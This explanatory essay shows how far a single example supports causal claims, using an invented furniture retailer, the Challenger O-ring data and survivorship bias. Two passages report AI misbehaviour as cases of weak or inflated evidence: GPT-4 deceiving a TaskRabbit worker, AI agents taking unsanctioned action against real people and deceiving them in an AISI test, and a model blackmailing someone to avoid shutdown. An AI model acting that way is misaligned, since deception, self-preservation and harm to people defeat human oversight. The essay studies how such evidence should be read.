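# What a single example can show about cause and effect

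## Causal claims, comparisons and single cases

A causal claim is a claim that one thing brought about another, or that things of one kind tend to bring about things of another kind. People often support such claims with a single example. Suppose that Alder, a furniture retailer, replaces its sales staff's commission with fixed salaries, and over the next year its profit rises from $2.0 million to $2.6 million. The owner of another shop hears the story and concludes that fixed salaries raise profits. The story and the conclusion may both be true, but working out how far the story supports the conclusion takes some care. Philosophers have argued about such inferences for centuries, and statisticians have more recently stated the problem exactly.

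### Cases, observations and claims

Alder is one case. A case is the unit under study, such as a firm, a country, a patient or an event, and an observation is one piece of information about a case. López and Bowers (2025), in *Experimental reasoning in process tracing*, point out that researchers often use the two words interchangeably. They illustrate the difference with the French Revolution, which is one case in the population of revolutions. A speech by Robespierre and the public tax accounts published in 1781 are observations relevant to it. Alder's monthly sales figures, its staff rotas and the owner's email announcing the new salaries are likewise observations of one case. So a person with only one example may know very little or a great deal about it.

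The shop owner also treats two different claims as one. "The salary change raised Alder's profit" is a singular (or "token") causal claim, about one particular event causing another. "Fixed salaries raise retailers' profits" is a general (or "type") causal claim, about what one kind of thing tends to do across many cases. Either can be true without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) collects the standard examples. Someone reaches for a cigarette, knocks over a bottle of ink and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not cause carpet stains in general. A golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole, but hitting trees does not generally help golfers. A general claim can also be true without any singular instance. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever died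 that way because nobody has ever drunk one.

General claims can also be true despite exceptions. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true even though most mosquitoes do not carry it. Fixed salaries might therefore have helped Alder while doing nothing for most shops, or they might help most shops even though something else caused Alder's good year.

### The missing half of every comparison

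Take the singular claim first. To claim that the new salaries raised Alder's profit is, on the usual reading, to claim that Alder made more money that year than it would have made had it kept paying commission. What would have happened in the same case without the supposed cause is the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin, puts this into notation. Each unit *u* has two potential outcomes: Y<sub>t</sub>(*u*), the outcome if the unit receives the treatment *t*, and Y<sub>c</sub>(*u*), the outcome if it receives the alternative *c*. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them:

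Y<sub>t</sub>(*u*) − Y<sub>c</sub>(*u*)

An effect is always relative to some alternative. Paying fixed salaries instead of commission may have a different effect from paying them instead of a share of the profits.

Here are Alder and three more invented retailers in the same year, with profits in millions of dollars.

| Firm | Pay scheme it used | Profit with fixed salaries | Profit with commission |
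|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Fixed salaries | 2.6 | hidden |
| Birch | Fixed salaries | 3.0 | hidden |
| Cedar | Commission | hidden | 1.4 |
| Dogwood | Commission | hidden | 1.6 |

Every row has a gap that observation cannot fill, because no firm can spend the same year under both schemes. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit.

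Alder made $2.0 million the year before, when it paid commission. Using that figure to fill the gap assumes that profit would have stayed the same if the pay scheme had. Such assumptions are sometimes reasonable. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the light come on feels sure of what would have happened otherwise, because the room was dark a moment ago and nothing else was going on. The same person would be much less sure if the light had been flickering by itself all evening. Retail profits also vary a good deal on their own, so the assumption is less safe for Alder.

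Even in a table of a thousand firms, one of the two profits in every row would be hidden. *Problem of causal inference*, on the statistician Stef van Buuren's website, treats this as a missing-data problem in which at least half of the information needed to calculate individual effects is always absent. López and Bowers stress that the problem does not depend on the number of cases or observations. Extra cases can, however, be used to estimate the missing values. Cedar's profit with commission might serve as an estimate of what Alder would have made with commission, and Alder's profit with salaries might do the same for Cedar.

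Holland describes two ways of justifying the substitution. A researcher can assume that two units would respond identically, as laboratory scientists do when they prepare samples to be alike in every respect they can think of. Or the researcher can estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single unit, using some members to estimate the average outcome with the treatment and others to estimate the average without it. Both depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

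Because these firms are invented, it is possible to look behind the curtain. The hidden figures are in brackets.

| Firm | Profit with fixed salaries | Profit with commission | Effect of fixed salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2.6 | (2.6) | 0 |
| Birch | 3.0 | (2.4) | +0.6 |
| Cedar | (1.6) | 1.4 | +0.2 |
| Dogwood | (1.2) | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Average | 2.1 | 2.0 | +0.1 |

Alder's profit rose by $0.6 million after the change, but the change did not cause any of that rise. The average effect across the four firms is a gain of $0.1 million, which is not the effect at any one of them. Holland warns that where effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about, however carefully statisticians estimate it.

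An outsider comparing the visible figures would find that the firms with fixed salaries made $2.8 million on average and the others $1.5 million. That gap of $1.3 million is thirteen times the true average effect. Only $0.3 million of it is the average effect of salaries on Alder and Birch. The other $1.0 million is a head start, since those two would have made $2.5 million on average even with commission, against $1.5 million for Cedar and Dogwood. A thousand firms that sorted themselves in the same way would show the same head start.

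Choosing the firms at random solves this problem only on average. There are six ways to choose two of the four firms for fixed salaries. The gap averages $0.1 million across all six, which is the right answer, but a single draw can give anything from −$1.1 million to $1.3 million. Larger groups make such large errors less likely.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Fixed salaries and high profits are correlated among the four firms. Brulé (2017), in *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships*, remarks that the maxim "correlation is not causation" is an important warning but explains very little about how correlation and causation are related. Fixed salaries may raise profits, but a correlation like this one can also arise in three other main ways.

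A retailer's profit can rise by chance after it changes its pay scheme. Profit moves every year for dozens of small, unconnected reasons, so out of a handful of firms that change their schemes in January, some will have a good year whatever the scheme does.

A correlation can come from reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Profitable firms can afford to promise wages that do not fall in a slow month, so high profits may lead to fixed salaries. Observed figures alone often cannot show which is the cause and which is the effect. Brulé gives the example of the season and the setting of a garden sprinkler. Two causal diagrams with the arrow pointing opposite ways can fit the same observations, and people reject one because they already know that adjusting a sprinkler will not bring on summer.

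It can also come from a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose developers built two thousand houses near Alder's shop. The new residents needed furniture, which raised profits. The builders also hired away local workers, so Alder had to offer steadier pay to keep its staff. Salaries and profits would then rise together because of the houses, even if neither affected the other.

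Confounding can also hide a real effect completely, as in this retail version of a pair of abstract models from Brulé. In the first world, half of all retailers have staff who work best on salary, half have staff who work best on commission, and every owner already pays the staff in the way that suits them. Only a mismatch lowers profit, so all the firms do equally well, and pay and profit show no correlation. In the second world, pay has no effect on profit anywhere. The records from the two worlds would be identical, yet a law requiring fixed salaries would hurt half the firms in the first and none in the second. Brulé therefore rejects the suggestion that a visible correlation is at least necessary for causation.

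### Hume and Anscombe on single causes

So far the singular claim has relied on comparisons, real or imagined. Some philosophers think it must also rely on a regularity, because one event can cause another only if events of those kinds are regularly connected. The view goes back to David Hume, who in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection* (1748) considers one billiard ball striking another and asks what an onlooker perceives in the single collision. The onlooker sees the first ball move and then the second, but nothing that binds the two together: "We only find, that the one does actually, in fact, follow the other." On Hume's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, for one kind of thing to cause another is for the two to be constantly conjoined, and a particular event counts as a cause because it is an instance of such a regularity. If Hume is right, whether the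 claim about Alder is true depends partly on what happens in other firms.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1971) attacked this way of thinking in *Causality and Determination*, a lecture at Cambridge. She observes that it is much easier to trace an effect back to its cause than to predict an effect from its cause. If a person falls ill with a contagious disease after exactly one contact with someone who has it, everyone concludes that the illness came from that contact. But a doctor asked beforehand whether the contact would lead to illness could only have answered "maybe". People thus know the cause without knowing any exceptionless rule, or even whether there is one. Anscombe holds that the core of causation is that effects derive from their causes, as a child derives from its parents, and that whether every similar cause would have a similar effect is a separate question.

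Anscombe also argues that people can observe causation in a single case. They see a knife cut bread or a cat drink milk, and cutting and drinking are already causal notions. Anyone who denies that these are observations of causation should also deny that people see billiard balls move, since by the same standard they see only a round patch in a series of positions.

The ink bottle and the golf ball seem to favour Anscombe, but a follower of Hume can reply that the descriptions are too coarse. Reaching for cigarettes does not regularly stain carpets, but an arm moving at that speed into a bottle of that shape, at that distance from the edge, perhaps always does. Davidson (1967), in *Causal Relations*, turns this reply into a compromise. He argues that a true singular causal claim implies that some law covers the two events under some description, but that a person can know the claim is true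 without knowing the law. This seems a sensible account of how people talk about causes, but it does not answer Anscombe's deeper doubt about whether there has to be any such law.

The dispute matters less than one might expect to someone deciding what to believe about Alder. It concerns what makes a singular causal claim true, and both sides need evidence that this particular claim is true. Hume needs evidence about what generally follows what, though he did not think this always means collecting more instances of the same thing. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* describe him as allowing that a mind with enough experience of causes can build an argument on a single experiment. Anscombe's patient can infer the source of the infection because doctors have already found the disease to be contagious and the patient had only one contact. With two contacts in the same week, the patient could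 no longer tell which was responsible. Anscombe distinguishes verbs for what people observe, such as "push" or "cut", from verbs like "infect", which involve a causal hypothesis. "Raised the firm's profit" belongs with "infect", because nobody observes a pay scheme raising profit, and the scheme was not the only thing that could have affected Alder's profit that year.

### Illustrating a claim and testing it

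The shop owner who tells Alder's story usually adds an account of how the change worked. Under commission, the sales staff competed for every customer. Once they were on salaries, they began to hand customers over to whichever colleague knew most about beds or sofas, more of those customers bought something, and profit went up. This is a mechanism, a chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. It makes the general claim much easier to understand, and a listener who thought fixed salaries could only make people lazy learns of another possibility.

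Used this way, the case is an illustration. One sign of this is that the story would work equally well if the firm were fictional, and Alder is fictional. A fictional firm can show a reader what a claim means and how it might come to be true, but it cannot provide evidence that the claim is true.

Testing a claim requires evidence that could have counted against it. López and Bowers describe researchers who find evidence that would seem very odd unless their explanation were right. The researchers then have to ask how probable the same evidence would be if a rival explanation were correct. López and Bowers take this question from the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose colleague Muriel Bristol said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, in random order, and asked her to pick out the four with the milk first. Someone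 who was guessing would get them all right one time in 70. Bristol reportedly got them all right. Her test was a single case with several observations, and it gave strong evidence against the rival explanation that she was guessing.

At Alder, the rival explanation for the rise in profit is the two thousand new houses. The rise itself doesn't help us choose between the houses and the salaries, since either would make it likely. It is also what made the story worth telling, and how an example was chosen affects what it can show. Other observations from the shop would be more useful. If the salaries were responsible, about as many people should have come in as before, but a larger share should have bought something, and the improvement should have begun after pay changed. If the houses were responsible, the number of visitors should have climbed as the new residents moved in, perhaps months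 before pay changed, while the share who bought something stayed about the same.

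## Deciding which claim the example has to support

Before looking for more evidence about Alder, the shop owner should write down, in one sentence, what the example has to show. That depends on how the owner will use it. If a business partner insists that shops without commission always lose money, one profitable shop without commission disproves the claim. An owner who is about to change the pay of twelve people needs to know more than that, and a bank lending money against the expected gain will also ask how big the gain is.

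People commonly use a single example to support any of six claims. Here they are as the owner might make them if Alder were a real firm, roughly in order of how much evidence they need.

| Claim | What the owner might say |
|---|---|
| This can happen | A retailer can drop commission and have a better year. |
| "Always" or "never" is false | Shops without commission do not always lose money. |
| This mechanism is conceivable and coherent | Salaried staff might share customers, and sharing might increase sales. |
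| This caused that here | The new salaries raised Alder's profit. |
| This usually causes that | Fixed salaries usually raise retailers' profits. |
| The effect is this large or this common | Fixed salaries raise profits by 30 percent, or at nine shops in ten. |

The order is only rough because the claims are of different kinds. For instance, a survey can show how common an effect is without explaining what happened at any one shop.

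### One talking pig

*Persuasion with Case Studies* (Siggelkow, 2007), an essay for management researchers, adapts a thought experiment from the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran. A visitor brings a pig into Siggelkow's living room and says it can talk. The visitor snaps their fingers, and the pig starts talking. When the visitor writes a report for a journal, the reviewers ask to see a few more pigs. Siggelkow rightly thinks this would be a silly response. The claim is that a pig can talk, and a second pig would add almost nothing to the evidence for it. Sensible reviewers would ask whether the voice really came from the pig, for example by asking whether anyone had searched the room for a loudspeaker.

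Siggelkow warns researchers that readers learn little from a single case if they never doubted that such a case existed. A case offers something like an existence proof in mathematics, which shows that there is at least one thing of a certain kind but not how many there are. A talking pig is exciting because everyone was sure that pigs could not talk. Alder shows that a retailer can drop commission and have a better year, but readers learn little from this because nobody was sure it was impossible.

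"Fixed salaries can raise a retailer's profit" is a causal claim, though it sounds just as modest. To prove it by example, the owner needs a shop where fixed salaries did raise profit. Salaries made no difference at Alder, and although they raised profit at Birch, the owner cannot tell that they did. Putting "can" before a causal verb therefore does not make a claim easy to support.

A single case can show that something is possible, but only if the observer has described the case correctly. In the 1960s the researchers Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs within a few years. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and appeared to have combined two words to name something new. But if the swan was swimming, she may have made one sign for the water and another for the bird. *Lessons from a Chimp*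 (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recounts how ape-language researchers wrote down the most impressive feats without estimating how often they would happen by chance. If one pair of signs in a thousand happens to suit the occasion, a chimpanzee who makes ten thousand pairs will produce about ten that look clever. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that a "sentence" of 16 signs consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

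Summerfield and colleagues tell this story as a warning to researchers who study whether AI models "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Some of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. OpenAI's GPT-4, for instance, became famous for trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceive them, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing on the model's behalf. Summerfield and colleagues compare such anecdotes to a tennis player calling a good serve out, which spectators could identify as cheating rather than a mistake only if it formed a pattern. Their warning seems right, but so does the reply that one confirmed instance establishes that a behaviour is possible, however little it reveals about how often to expect it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their paper, disclosed that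 AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own tests, and that the main agent had tried to deceive people without being instructed to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", but says the institute cannot yet say how likely it is in other settings. Studying the tendency required further experiments. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test and found that the model responsible for most of the incident frequently attacked again, and that models from other companies gave similar results.

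### Why one exception refutes "always" but not "usually"

A talking pig also refutes the claim that pigs never talk. In the same way, one shop that drops commission and makes money refutes the business partner's claim that such shops always lose money. You don't need to know why the shop made money or compare it with other shops, as long as the claim clearly covers this shop.

Claims about what usually happens are harder to refute. Suppose one consultant says that fixed salaries raise profits at 90 percent of shops and another says 50 percent. The owner picks a shop at random and somehow learns that salaries did not raise its profit. If the first consultant is right, the probability of that result was 0.1. If the second is right, it was 0.5. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if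 the claim is false:

0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2

Here "false" means that the second consultant's figure is correct. The owner updates a belief by multiplying its odds by the ratio. Someone who thought the two consultants equally likely to be right should now think the second five times as likely, so the 90 percent claim has a probability of about 17 percent. If they had favoured the first consultant by ten to one, they should still favour the first, but by two to one.

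The table gives the likelihood ratios for some other pairs of claims.

| Claim and its rival | One shop where salaries raised profit | One shop where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always, against 50 percent | 2 | 0 |
| 90 percent, against 50 percent | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90 percent, against 10 percent | 9 | 0.11 |

The factor for "always" is zero because an exception could not occur if salaries raised profits at every shop. Any odds multiplied by zero are zero, so no number of later successes can raise them again. The odds of the 90 percent claim can recover quite quickly, because three successes more than make up for one exception (0.2 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 is about 1.17).

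This arithmetic assumes that the owner is right about the shop. If people misjudge such results one time in 20, in either direction, then an apparent exception has a probability of 0.05 even when salaries always work, and the ratio is 0.1 instead of zero. A single doubtful exception is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a well-supported "always". The arithmetic also assumes that the owner did not go looking for an exception. Even if the 90 percent claim is true, any ten shops have a 65 percent chance of including at least one where salaries failed.

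Refuting "always" also achieves less than it may seem to. Siggelkow accepts that one counterexample can be enough to falsify a theory, but notes that theories are simplifications, so a determined critic can nearly always find a case that does not quite fit. The critic then has to explain why that case matters. The business partner who said "always" may well have meant "usually", and will still believe that after hearing about Alder.

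### Making a mechanism believable

One case can give a good deal of support to the claim that salaries *might* raise profits by making staff share their customers, because a listener can check whether each step could lead to the next. A fictional shop allows this too, but its author could, without anybody noticing, include a step that would never work, such as salespeople willingly handing over their best customers. If the staff at a real shop did hand over their customers, that step is at least feasible.

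But a coherent mechanism may not be operating, and it is usually easy to think of another that would produce the opposite result. Salaried staff may also stop bothering with difficult customers, so fewer people buy anything. Someone who heard only this version would find it just as easy to follow.

Siggelkow describes three ways researchers can use a case without needing it to prove a general theory. A case can motivate a question by showing that it matters in practice, and a counterexample to an existing theory often does this well. It can inspire new ideas, because someone immersed in the details of one organisation notices things that existing theories leave out. And it can illustrate a theory by giving readers a concrete instance of each abstract term. Siggelkow's study of the investment company Vanguard used one firm in all three ways. Vanguard's activities formed a system so complicated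 that it was unlikely to have appeared all at once, which raised the question of how firms develop such systems. Siggelkow found little help in the existing literature, so the study developed new concepts from Vanguard's history and then used the same history to illustrate them. In a study of the clothing company Liz Claiborne, the theory came mostly from conceptual work, and the company served mainly as an illustration.

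Siggelkow's rule of thumb is that the grander a theory's claims, the more convincing it should be to a reader who has skipped the case. Expecting readers to believe that one thing leads to another because of one example is, in Siggelkow's words, "asking too much of a single case study". But a single case can let a researcher observe an idea more directly than a large sample does. Somebody who spends a month at Alder can watch whether the staff share customers. Researchers who study thousands of firms often have to rely on a distant proxy, and Siggelkow guesses that they have used the ratio of research spending to sales to represent hundreds of different concepts.

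Siggelkow also uses "illustration" for a case that shows a mechanism really operated and produced the outcome. Showing this would test the claim about Alder, and it would take more than a vivid description.

### What happened to Phineas Gage

A singular causal claim is about one case, so one case isn't too small a sample for it. But supporting the claim also requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the cause, and this is much easier to establish in some cases than in others. Siggelkow gives the example of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway foreman who was packing gunpowder into a hole when it exploded. The explosion drove an iron rod through his head. Gage lived for another 12 years, but his character changed. He had been even-tempered and good at carrying out his plans, but he became impatient and foul-mouthed and kept making plans and abandoning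 them.

Few people would say that Gage's character was about to change anyway, because the change was large and followed a sudden injury, and his earlier life gives a reasonable idea of how he would have gone on behaving. Siggelkow adds that the accident can, at least as a first approximation, count as a random event, whereas the features that make a company special usually arise from within it. Growing impatience in Gage did not cause the explosion, but Alder's owner chose to pay salaries, and the new houses may have prompted that choice as well as raising profit.

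Even Gage's case supports some claims about the cause better than others. "The accident changed Gage's character" is hard to doubt. "Damage to the frontal lobes changed Gage's character" is more specific and a little less certain, since surviving an explosion might also change someone's temper in other ways. "The frontal lobes help people carry out their plans" is a claim about people in general. Observers did draw general conclusions like this from the case, but they had to assume that Gage's brain had worked like other people's.

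### Most shops, and by how much

Suppose the owner knew that salaries had raised profit at one shop picked at random. That is far more than anyone knows about Alder, but it would still be only weak evidence that salaries usually work. As the table of likelihood ratios shows, the success is only 1.8 times as likely under the 90 percent claim as under the 50 percent claim. An owner who thought the two claims equally likely would raise their confidence in the 90 percent claim from 50 percent to 64 percent.

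The same success is much stronger evidence against the view that salaries hardly ever work. It is nine times as likely if salaries work 90 percent of the time as if they work 10 percent of the time, so an owner who began undecided between those two rates should now be 90 percent confident in the higher one. How much one case can show about a tendency depends on which alternatives people take seriously. It also depends on the random choice, which most stories about successful companies lack.

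One case is a poor guide to how common an effect is. If salaries worked at only 5 percent of shops, a check of one shop would still find a success one time in 20. A success at the only shop checked gives an observed rate of 100 percent, but nearly every true rate between 5 and 100 percent remains plausible.

A single case can give at most one number for the size of an effect, and that number is easy to misread. Salaries caused none of Alder's 30 percent rise. Even an owner who knew the true effect at Birch would not know that it was six times the average, or that salaries would have done harm at Dogwood. The usual formula for estimating how much a quantity varies divides by the number of cases minus one, which is zero for a single case.

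### How the claim grows within one article

Writers seldom announce that they are moving from one of these claims to another. Here is how a trade magazine might report on Alder.

> Alder, a furniture retailer, stopped paying commission last January, and by December its profit had risen 30 percent. A shop can clearly do without commission. Alder's staff no longer had to compete, so they shared their customers, and sales rose as a result. Retailers that stop paying commission get better teamwork and higher profits. A shop that makes $2 million a year in profit is missing out on another $600,000 if it still pays commission.

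The second sentence claims only that something is possible, and Alder's year supports it. The third describes a mechanism, but the words "and sales followed" also suggest that this mechanism raised Alder's profit. The fourth is about retailers in general, although the writer has mentioned only one. The last attributes all of Alder's rise to salaries and predicts the same rise for every shop of that size. A reader who agreed with each sentence in turn could accept the $600,000 without noticing that the article contains no evidence from any other shop and no estimate of what Alder would have made with commission.

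A claim can also grow as a finding passes from one text to another. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic built a fictional scenario in which a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, and they removed its other options until blackmail was the best way left to avoid shutdown. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes one resulting headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The researchers had shown what a model could do under heavy pressure, but the headline reads like a statement of what such systems generally do. Summerfield and colleagues observe that even careful caveats in a paper do not stop later writers from citing it as firmer evidence than it is.

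The trade magazine's writer may not notice the change. If asked to defend the $600,000, the writer can answer that Alder proves a shop can do without commission, which is true but wasn't the claim in question.

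## Finding out how the example was chosen

The shop owner heard about Alder from a friend or a trade magazine, rather than picking it from a list of retailers, and heard about it because its profit had gone up. If profit had stayed at $2.0 million, nobody would have repeated the story. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, quoted by Mitchell in 2004, held that a story picked because it fits a claim adds no information about whether the claim is true. Simple arithmetic supports this, even though the story can be accurate in every detail.

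### How many cases somebody looked through

Suppose 30 percent of shops will fit a certain theory about retailers if it is true, and 10 percent will fit it by luck or for other reasons if it is false. The owner draws one shop at random and finds that it fits. That result is three times as likely if the theory is true (0.3 ÷ 0.1), so an owner who began 50 percent confident in the theory should now be 75 percent confident.

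Now suppose that a believer in the theory reads the histories of 50 shops and tells the owner about one that fits. The shop and the story may be exactly the same as before, but the owner has learned only that a search of 50 shops found at least one fitting case. This would almost certainly happen whether or not the theory is true. The probability is 1 − 0.7<sup>50</sup>, or practically 1, if the theory is true, and 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.995, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.005, so the undecided owner should move from 50 percent to 50.1 percent.

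| Shops searched | Chance of finding a fit if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

Dawes's "no information" is therefore where a long search ends up. A short search destroys only part of the evidence.

The person who searched for the example knows much more than the listener. Suppose they checked the shops one at a time and stopped at the first that fitted. Each miss multiplies the ratio by 0.7 ÷ 0.9. A fit at the first shop gives a ratio of 3, but a fit at the sixth gives about 0.85, which is slight evidence against the theory, and a fit at the twelfth gives about 0.19. A full count would be better still. The believer could have brought the owner the same excellent example whether 14 of the 50 shops fitted or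 only 5, but 14 would favour the theory by more than 500 to one, and 5 would count against it by more than 300 to one.

An example can be selected for its outcome even if nobody searched for one. If forty retailers drop commission in the same year, and one shop in ten has a 30 percent rise in profit in any ordinary year, about four of them will have a story like Alder's by chance. The rest will have nothing a magazine would print. So it helps to ask whoever tells the story whether they would have told it if it had ended differently. If the owner's sister runs Alder and would have told the owner about her year however it went, the example is much closer to a random draw.

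Dawes's point does not affect claims about what is possible. Even if the visitor with the talking pig auditioned a million pigs to find it, that pig still shows that a pig can talk. Selection also mainly weakens the evidence from facts that were used to select the example. The magazine chose Alder because of its profit, so the rise in profit is poor evidence. But the magazine never looked at how many people came into the shop, so that number can still help to separate the effect of the salaries from the effect of the new houses.

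### Firms that vanish

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they turned out. In *Selection bias*, Farrell (2003) accuses popular management books of it. Farrell says that anyone arguing that taking risks leads to success must look at firms that took risks and firms that did not, and in both groups at firms that did well and firms that did badly. An author who studies only successful risk-takers cannot know whether far more risk-takers failed. Farrell's targets were *Built to Last*, which examined 18 companies that had been great for a long time, and *Good to Great*, though Farrell had not read either and relied on a description in *The Economist*. Both books included less successful companies for comparison, so the charge fits them less well than it fits much of the genre.

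The organisational researcher Jerker Denrell makes the same point to students by telling them that all successful executives brush their teeth, yet nobody thinks this explains their success (Krakovsky, 2004). Denrell also recalls a seminar whose speaker had found that people who start several companies are unusually persistent and good at winning over sceptics. Denrell thought that a person also needs these qualities to fail spectacularly. A bad idea loses far more money when its owner refuses to give up and persuades other people to fund it.

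A researcher who isn't trying to favor successful firms can still choose a misleading example, because failed firms close and leave few records. Denrell (2003) argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that this survivorship bias can make a risky practice look profitable even if it is unrelated to performance among all the firms that tried it.

Suppose there are 1,000 risky firms and 1,000 cautious ones. Results in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0. The risky firms' results are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1 for the cautious firms. Any firm whose result falls below −1 goes out of business and disappears from the records.

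| | Risky firms | Cautious firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average result of all firms | 0 | 0 |
| Firms that vanish | 309 | 159 |
| Average result of the survivors | 1.02 | 0.29 |
| Firms with a result above 3 | 67 | 1 |

Cutting off the bottom of a distribution raises the average of what remains, and it raises it more when the distribution is wide. With a standard deviation of σ and a cut-off at −1, the survivors' average is

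σ × φ(1/σ) ÷ Φ(1/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. For the risky firms this is 2 × 0.352 ÷ 0.691, or 1.02, and for the cautious firms it is 0.242 ÷ 0.841, or 0.29. A consultant who surveyed every firm still trading would conclude that risk pays. The consultant would have measured everything correctly and left out nobody who could be found.

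Risk can look beneficial even when it does harm. If the risky firms' true average were −0.5 instead of 0, those that survived would still average about 0.79, well above the cautious survivors. A writer who studied only the outstanding firms, with results above 3, would find 67 risky firms for every cautious one.

The surviving firms are not necessarily the more skilful ones either. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a simple model in which the survivors' average skill can rise at first and later fall, even though skill in the model is unrelated to risk-taking. *A normative theory of luck* reviews another model in which early luck builds on itself, so the most successful may have less merit than those a little below them.

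How much this matters depends on how many failures are missing. A researcher who listed every shop that opened in 2015 and then traced them all would not have the problem. Researchers who study investment funds have taken it seriously because funds that do badly tend to close and drop out of the databases. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) reports that work on mutual funds found that the bias grows with the length of the period and the volatility of the returns, as one would expect from the figures for risky and cautious firms. Some funds had seemed to beat the others year after year, but most of that consistency disappeared once researchers corrected for the missing funds.

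Hirshleifer and Plotkin (2021), in *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits*, model firms that decide one after another whether to take on the same kind of project. Each firm looks at the results of earlier firms, but failures are less likely than successes to become known. Suppose a good project succeeds 60 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent, and that everyone hears about every success but only half the failures. If 100 firms try the bad project, the next manager hears of 40 successes and 30 failures, a success rate of 57 percent, so the project looks like a good one. Managers who saw every result would be certain to abandon a bad project eventually, but managers who forget about the unreported failures may never do so. Managers can correct the error by finding out how many firms tried. If they know that 100 did, they can work out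 that the 30 unreported projects failed.

Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures as well as successes. Krakovsky writes that they said they had not, because they were interested in success.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart less than two minutes after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a main ring and a second one behind it. After flights, crews recovered the boosters and engineers inspected the rings. The engineers sometimes found erosion, where gas had burned away part of a ring, or signs of blow-by, where gas had got past a ring before it sealed.

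In a teleconference with NASA managers the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching. Participants later described the call to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Accounts of the temperature forecast for launch time range from 26°F to 31°F. The engineers recommended waiting until the rings would be at least 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

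Their main reason was a single case, a shuttle launch in January 1985 that followed a spell of severe cold. The rings were at a calculated 53°F. Gas had blown past the main ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the parts, believed that cold made the rubber too hard to fill the gap in time. He compared the difference to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

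Someone on the call answered that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by, with its rings at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight had been much worse. When asked to put numbers on the danger, he had none beyond what the engineers had already presented.

A warm flight with damage disproves the claim that only cold damages O-rings, but it does not show whether cold makes damage more likely. The cold flight does not show that either. Answering that question required knowing how often shuttles came back undamaged from warm launches and from cold ones.

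George Hardy, a senior NASA manager, said he was appalled by the engineers' recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then changed its recommendation and supported the launch. Lund later testified that the engineers had always had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly, but that evening they were trying to prove that it would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not fail.

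### Seven flights and twenty-three

When the commission reviewed the decision, it found that the managers had considered temperature only for the seven flights with damaged rings. According to *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999), the flight at 53°F had two damaged rings, the flights at 57, 58 and 63°F had one each, two flights at 70°F had one each, and the flight at 75°F had two. On a graph these points form a shallow U, with the most damage at the two ends and no sign that damage was worse in the cold.

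A small change in the data could have weakened even the U shape. In *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, Cherry asks whether people would have read the graph differently if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

Inspectors had examined the rings from 16 other flights and found no damage. This is how all 23 look together.

| Temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
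|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–70°F | 2 | 8 |
| 72–75°F | 1 | 3 |
| 76–81°F | 0 | 5 |

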